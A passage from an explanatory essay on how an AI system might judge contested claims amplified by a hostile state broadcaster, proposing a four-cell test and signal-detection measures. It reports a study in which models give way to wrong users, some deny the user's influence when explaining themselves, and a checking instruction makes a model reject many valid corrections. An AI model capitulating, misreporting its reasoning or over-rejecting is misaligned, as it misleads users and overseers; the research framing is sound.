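Both answers report the broadcaster's involvement. The poor one rejects the story because of it, while the good one mentions it after the verdict, next to the accusation that rests on the broadcaster's word. Many readers would assume that the broadcaster's dishonesty had affected the measurements, so the final sentence points out that the broadcaster did not do the tests.

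The poor answer also never mentions the accusation of deliberate poisoning. A reader who later finds the laboratory report will see that the system was wrong about the solvent and may conclude that it was wrong to reject the rest of the story.

If the system can't find the laboratory's own copy of the results, the evidence is weaker and the answer should open differently. It might begin, "Probably, but the only copy of the results I could find is a screenshot on a state broadcaster's website, and I couldn't confirm it with the laboratory." The first sentence should now mention the broadcaster because the evidence depends on its honesty.

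### Warnings that lower belief in true claims

Even in the good answer, the sentence about the broadcaster could make readers doubt the claim about the solvent. Experiments with warnings suggest that this risk is real and depends on the wording.

In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020) showed Americans true and false headlines. Some participants received a general warning about misleading information on social media, which lowered their belief in both the true and the false headlines. Others saw "Disputed" or "Rated false" tags on particular false headlines. The tags lowered belief in those headlines and had no measurable effect on the rest. "Rated false" lowered belief more than the vaguer "Disputed".

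In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested other common measures on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false information, but they also made factual information seem less credible.

Warnings do more damage when they are wrong. In *Fake Claims of Fake News*, Freeze, Baumgartner and colleagues (2021) told some participants that accurate news they had read was misleading. Those participants found the news less credible and discarded correct information from it. ChatGPT's mistaken fact-checks had a similar effect in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues. The poor answer gives the newcomer the same kind of mistaken warning about the laboratory report.

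There is less evidence about labels that identify state media. Nassetta and Gross (2020), in *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign misinformation*, found that labelling the Russian outlet RT as state-controlled could reduce the influence of its election misinformation, but only if the label was too prominent to miss. Arnold, Reckendorf and Wintersieck (2021), in *Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation*, report that people became less likely to believe and share an anonymous account's political messages when an alert identified the account as belonging to the Russian government.

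The goal in both studies was to lower belief. Testing whether a label also lowers belief in true claims would require putting it on accurate reports. Altay and Gilardi (2024) did this with a different label, in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*. Among 4,976 American and British participants, the label "AI-generated" lowered the perceived accuracy of both true and false headlines. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

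The label "AI-generated" describes how a headline was made, and "state-controlled" describes who owns an outlet. Neither is a judgment of the content, but people in the study treated the "AI-generated" label as one. A state-media label may have a larger effect because it also suggests a motive to deceive.

These results support using specific wording. A general warning such as "Beware of foreign disinformation about the water" is likely to reduce belief in the solvent as well as the poisoning, whereas "The broadcaster has offered no evidence that anyone did this on purpose" applies only to the poisoning claim. Putting the verdict first and saying who did the tests also seem sensible, but these experiments didn't examine either. A developer could find out by showing the good answer to several hundred people, with the last two sentences removed for half of them, and asking everyone how likely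 it is that the water contains solvent and that someone put it there deliberately.

### The four-cell test

The same design works on the AI system. Researchers need true claims and false claims, each spread by either an ordinary amplifier, such as a local newspaper, or a disreputable one, such as the hostile broadcaster. That makes four cells. In each, they record the share of claims that the system accepts. The results might look like this:

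| | Ordinary amplifier | Disreputable amplifier |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| False claims accepted | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Discernment | 0.50 | 0.45 |

If an audit tested only false claims, the system would seem to have improved, because it accepts a third as many when the broadcaster spreads them. When true claims are included, discernment drops from 0.50 to 0.45, because acceptance falls by 25 points for true claims and only 20 points for false ones.

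Whether the extra suspicion is worthwhile depends on how many of the broadcaster's claims are true. Out of 100 claims of which *T* are true, it wrongly rejects another 0.25*T* true claims and correctly rejects another 0.20(100 − *T*) false ones. These are equal when *T* is about 44, so the extra suspicion reduces total errors only if fewer than about 44% of the claims are true. If wrongly dismissing a true warning about drinking water is four times as bad as repeating a false one, the threshold falls to about 17%. A system that judged the evidence well could do better than either column shows.

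The researchers should present each claim, with the same evidence, under both amplifiers, so that only the amplifier can explain a difference in the answers. They should also run every claim with no amplifier. Otherwise they can't tell whether the broadcaster makes the system's answers more skeptical or the newspaper makes them less so.

The claims must be ones the model can't remember from training, such as claims about invented towns. The researchers could decide which towns have contaminated water, simulate laboratory results with known error rates, and write the reports and news stories from those results. Some false claims should rest on ordinary false alarms, and others on flaws that a careful reader could find, such as a sample from the wrong town.

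The researchers would also need two sets of claims. In the first, a full report is available and the amplifier has only repeated it, so the amplifier's identity should not affect the system's answer. In the second, the amplifier's word is the only evidence, so the system should trust a broadcaster with a record of deception less than a careful newspaper. A system that treats the broadcaster and the newspaper identically in both sets has learned to ignore sources altogether, and it will accept claims that the broadcaster attributes to invented anonymous officials.

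A small test can detect the drop in belief in true claims but not the drop in discernment. With 100 independent claims in each cell, belief in true claims falls by 0.25, with a margin of error of about 0.13. Discernment falls by 0.05, with a margin of about 0.16, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Reducing that margin to 0.05 would take about 1,100 claims per cell, or somewhat fewer if using the same claims in both columns makes the comparison more precise. Researchers should therefore publish all four numbers, not only the discernment scores.

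### Sensitivity and bias

Another limitation of discernment is that it can change just because a system becomes more cautious, even if its ability to tell true claims from false ones stays the same. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, measures caution and this ability separately.

The theory assumes that each claim produces some degree of conviction in the system, which accepts the claim if the conviction is above a threshold. True claims produce more conviction on average, but the two groups overlap, so with any threshold the system accepts some false claims and rejects some true ones. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two groups' average convictions, in standard deviations. Bias, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. It is negative when the system accepts claims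 readily and positive when it is reluctant to accept them.

If *H* is the share of true claims accepted and *F* is the share of false claims accepted, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. For the ordinary amplifier in the example, *z*(0.80) is 0.842 and *z*(0.30) is −0.524, which give a sensitivity of 1.37 and a bias of −0.16. For the disreputable amplifier, the values are 0.126 and −1.282, which give a sensitivity of 1.41 and a bias of 0.58.

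So the system is about as good at telling true claims from false ones when the broadcaster is involved, and may even be slightly better. Discernment fell because the system's threshold rose, meaning it demanded stronger evidence whenever the broadcaster's name appeared. The developer needs to fix that threshold rather than improve how the system reads laboratory reports.

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to a related problem, whether a model changes its answer when a user disagrees. They tested seven models from four developers on questions in subjects such as law, health and mathematics. For each model, they kept questions it answered consistently, up to 150 it got right and 150 it got wrong. A simulated user then pushed the model towards a wrong answer on the first group and the right answer on the second. *H* is the share of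 cases in which the model gave way when the user was right, and *F* is the share in which it gave way when the user was wrong.

Llama 3.3 70B gave in to users who were wrong in 96% to 100% of conversations, depending on the kind of pressure. It also gave in to users who were right almost every time, so a test that measured only whether models accept corrections would have ranked it near the top. The GPT-6 Luna models gave in to users who were wrong in at most 25% of conversations and had the highest sensitivity, between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models had sensitivities below 0.9.

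In some conversations the user cited a textbook without describing its contents. The model couldn't look the book up, and the book existed only when the user was right. Compared with plain disagreement, these citations made five of the seven models more likely to give way. They also lowered sensitivity in four, even though a model could have gained an advantage by recognising the real books. A broadcaster that mentions "an independent laboratory" without linking to a report may benefit in the same way. Forceful wording mattered less, and stronger statements made the GPT-6 models less likely to give way.

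Basta and colleagues also tested an instruction that told three of the models to check again when a claim rested on the user's word, and to change an answer only if an argument or fact survived the check. A developer might write something similar in a system prompt about disputed stories. When users claimed authority, the instruction reduced how often Llama gave in to users who were wrong from 97% to 11%, but it also reduced how often Llama accepted claims from users who were right from 99% to 38%. With GPT-6 Luna, bias under the same pressure rose by 0.82 and sensitivity didn't improve.

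A shift of that size can make a model reject many more valid corrections. A model with a sensitivity of 1.6 and no bias would accept 79% of valid corrections and 21% of invalid ones. If its bias rose to 0.82 and its sensitivity stayed the same, it would accept 49% of valid corrections and 5% of invalid ones. A developer who looked only at the invalid corrections would think the instruction had worked very well.

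The method has limits. The theory assumes that conviction varies equally in both groups, which Basta and colleagues didn't test. The questions a model gets wrong may also be harder than the ones it gets right. The four-cell test avoids this problem between its columns by using the same claims for both amplifiers. The figures also don't predict how these models would handle the reservoir story, because a user who argues with a model is a different kind of influence from a broadcaster in its search results.

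Human coders agreed closely on whether a model had given way to the user (an agreement score of 0.91) but much less on how it explained itself (0.47). Some models also denied the user's influence, and Ministral 8B did so in 30.5% of the cases in which it had abandoned a correct answer. Researchers building a test should therefore score the verdict itself and not rely on asking a model whether the broadcaster's name affected it.

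The second finding is that a model's behaviour in one setting may not predict its behaviour in another. In a separate experiment, the models acted as customer-support agents that could change an account only for verified users. Five of the seven never broke that rule, including Llama, which had abandoned almost every correct answer under pressure. A developer should therefore test the product that people use, with its search tool and system prompt in place.

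### Objections to the procedure

A model may guess the source even when its name is hidden, because state broadcasters have recognisable phrases and favourite subjects, and the model may have read thousands of their articles. Researchers can measure this by asking the model to pick the source of each hidden-name summary from four outlets. The hiding works if the model is right about 25% of the time, which is no better than chance, but if it is right 80% of the time, the first model call needs to rewrite the material more thoroughly, in the same plain style for every source. Researchers can also put false names on the summaries and see whether the verdicts change. Some guessing will remain, but a model that has to guess should still be less influenced than one that sees the name.

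If hiding the names leaves nothing to judge, the claim rests entirely on somebody's word, and the model should check that person's record. In a data void, it may find neither independent evidence nor a useful record. It should then say that nobody has established whether the claim is true and suggest what would settle it. "I don't know" will frustrate someone who has to decide whether to drink the water, so the answer should still include any easy precaution.

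The procedure also takes time and money because it needs several model calls and perhaps more searches, which would be wasteful for a question about football results. If one question in 50 concerns a contested story, and only those questions get the procedure, using six calls instead of one, the average rises from 1 call to 1.1. Recognising contested questions is the harder part, and some will be missed. One inexpensive check is to answer a question twice, with and without the sources' names, and to investigate further only when the verdicts differ. This would miss cases in which both verdicts are wrong for the same reason.

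A more serious worry is that propagandists will gain an audience. The broadcaster can quote the words "very likely, yes" and leave out the paragraph about deliberate poisoning. It can also choose which true stories to promote, so that millions of people ask about one country's water and nobody asks about another's. Judging each claim correctly does not correct that imbalance. Propagandists who learn the procedure may also start forging laboratory reports, since it gives documents more weight than slogans.

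The procedure offers some protection against forgeries. If the only copy of a report comes from the broadcaster, step 4 takes the broadcaster's record into account again, and the answer should state that the laboratory hasn't confirmed the document. The procedure doesn't correct for propagandists' choice of subject, and a developer who cares about that would have to address it elsewhere, such as in the stories a news product recommends. But refusing to discuss a subject because propagandists like it would let them decide what an AI system can talk about. It would also conflict with OpenAI's position in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that people should be able to use AI to explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions. Propagandists can also exploit a denial once people find out that it was wrong, as happened with the Ukrainian laboratories.
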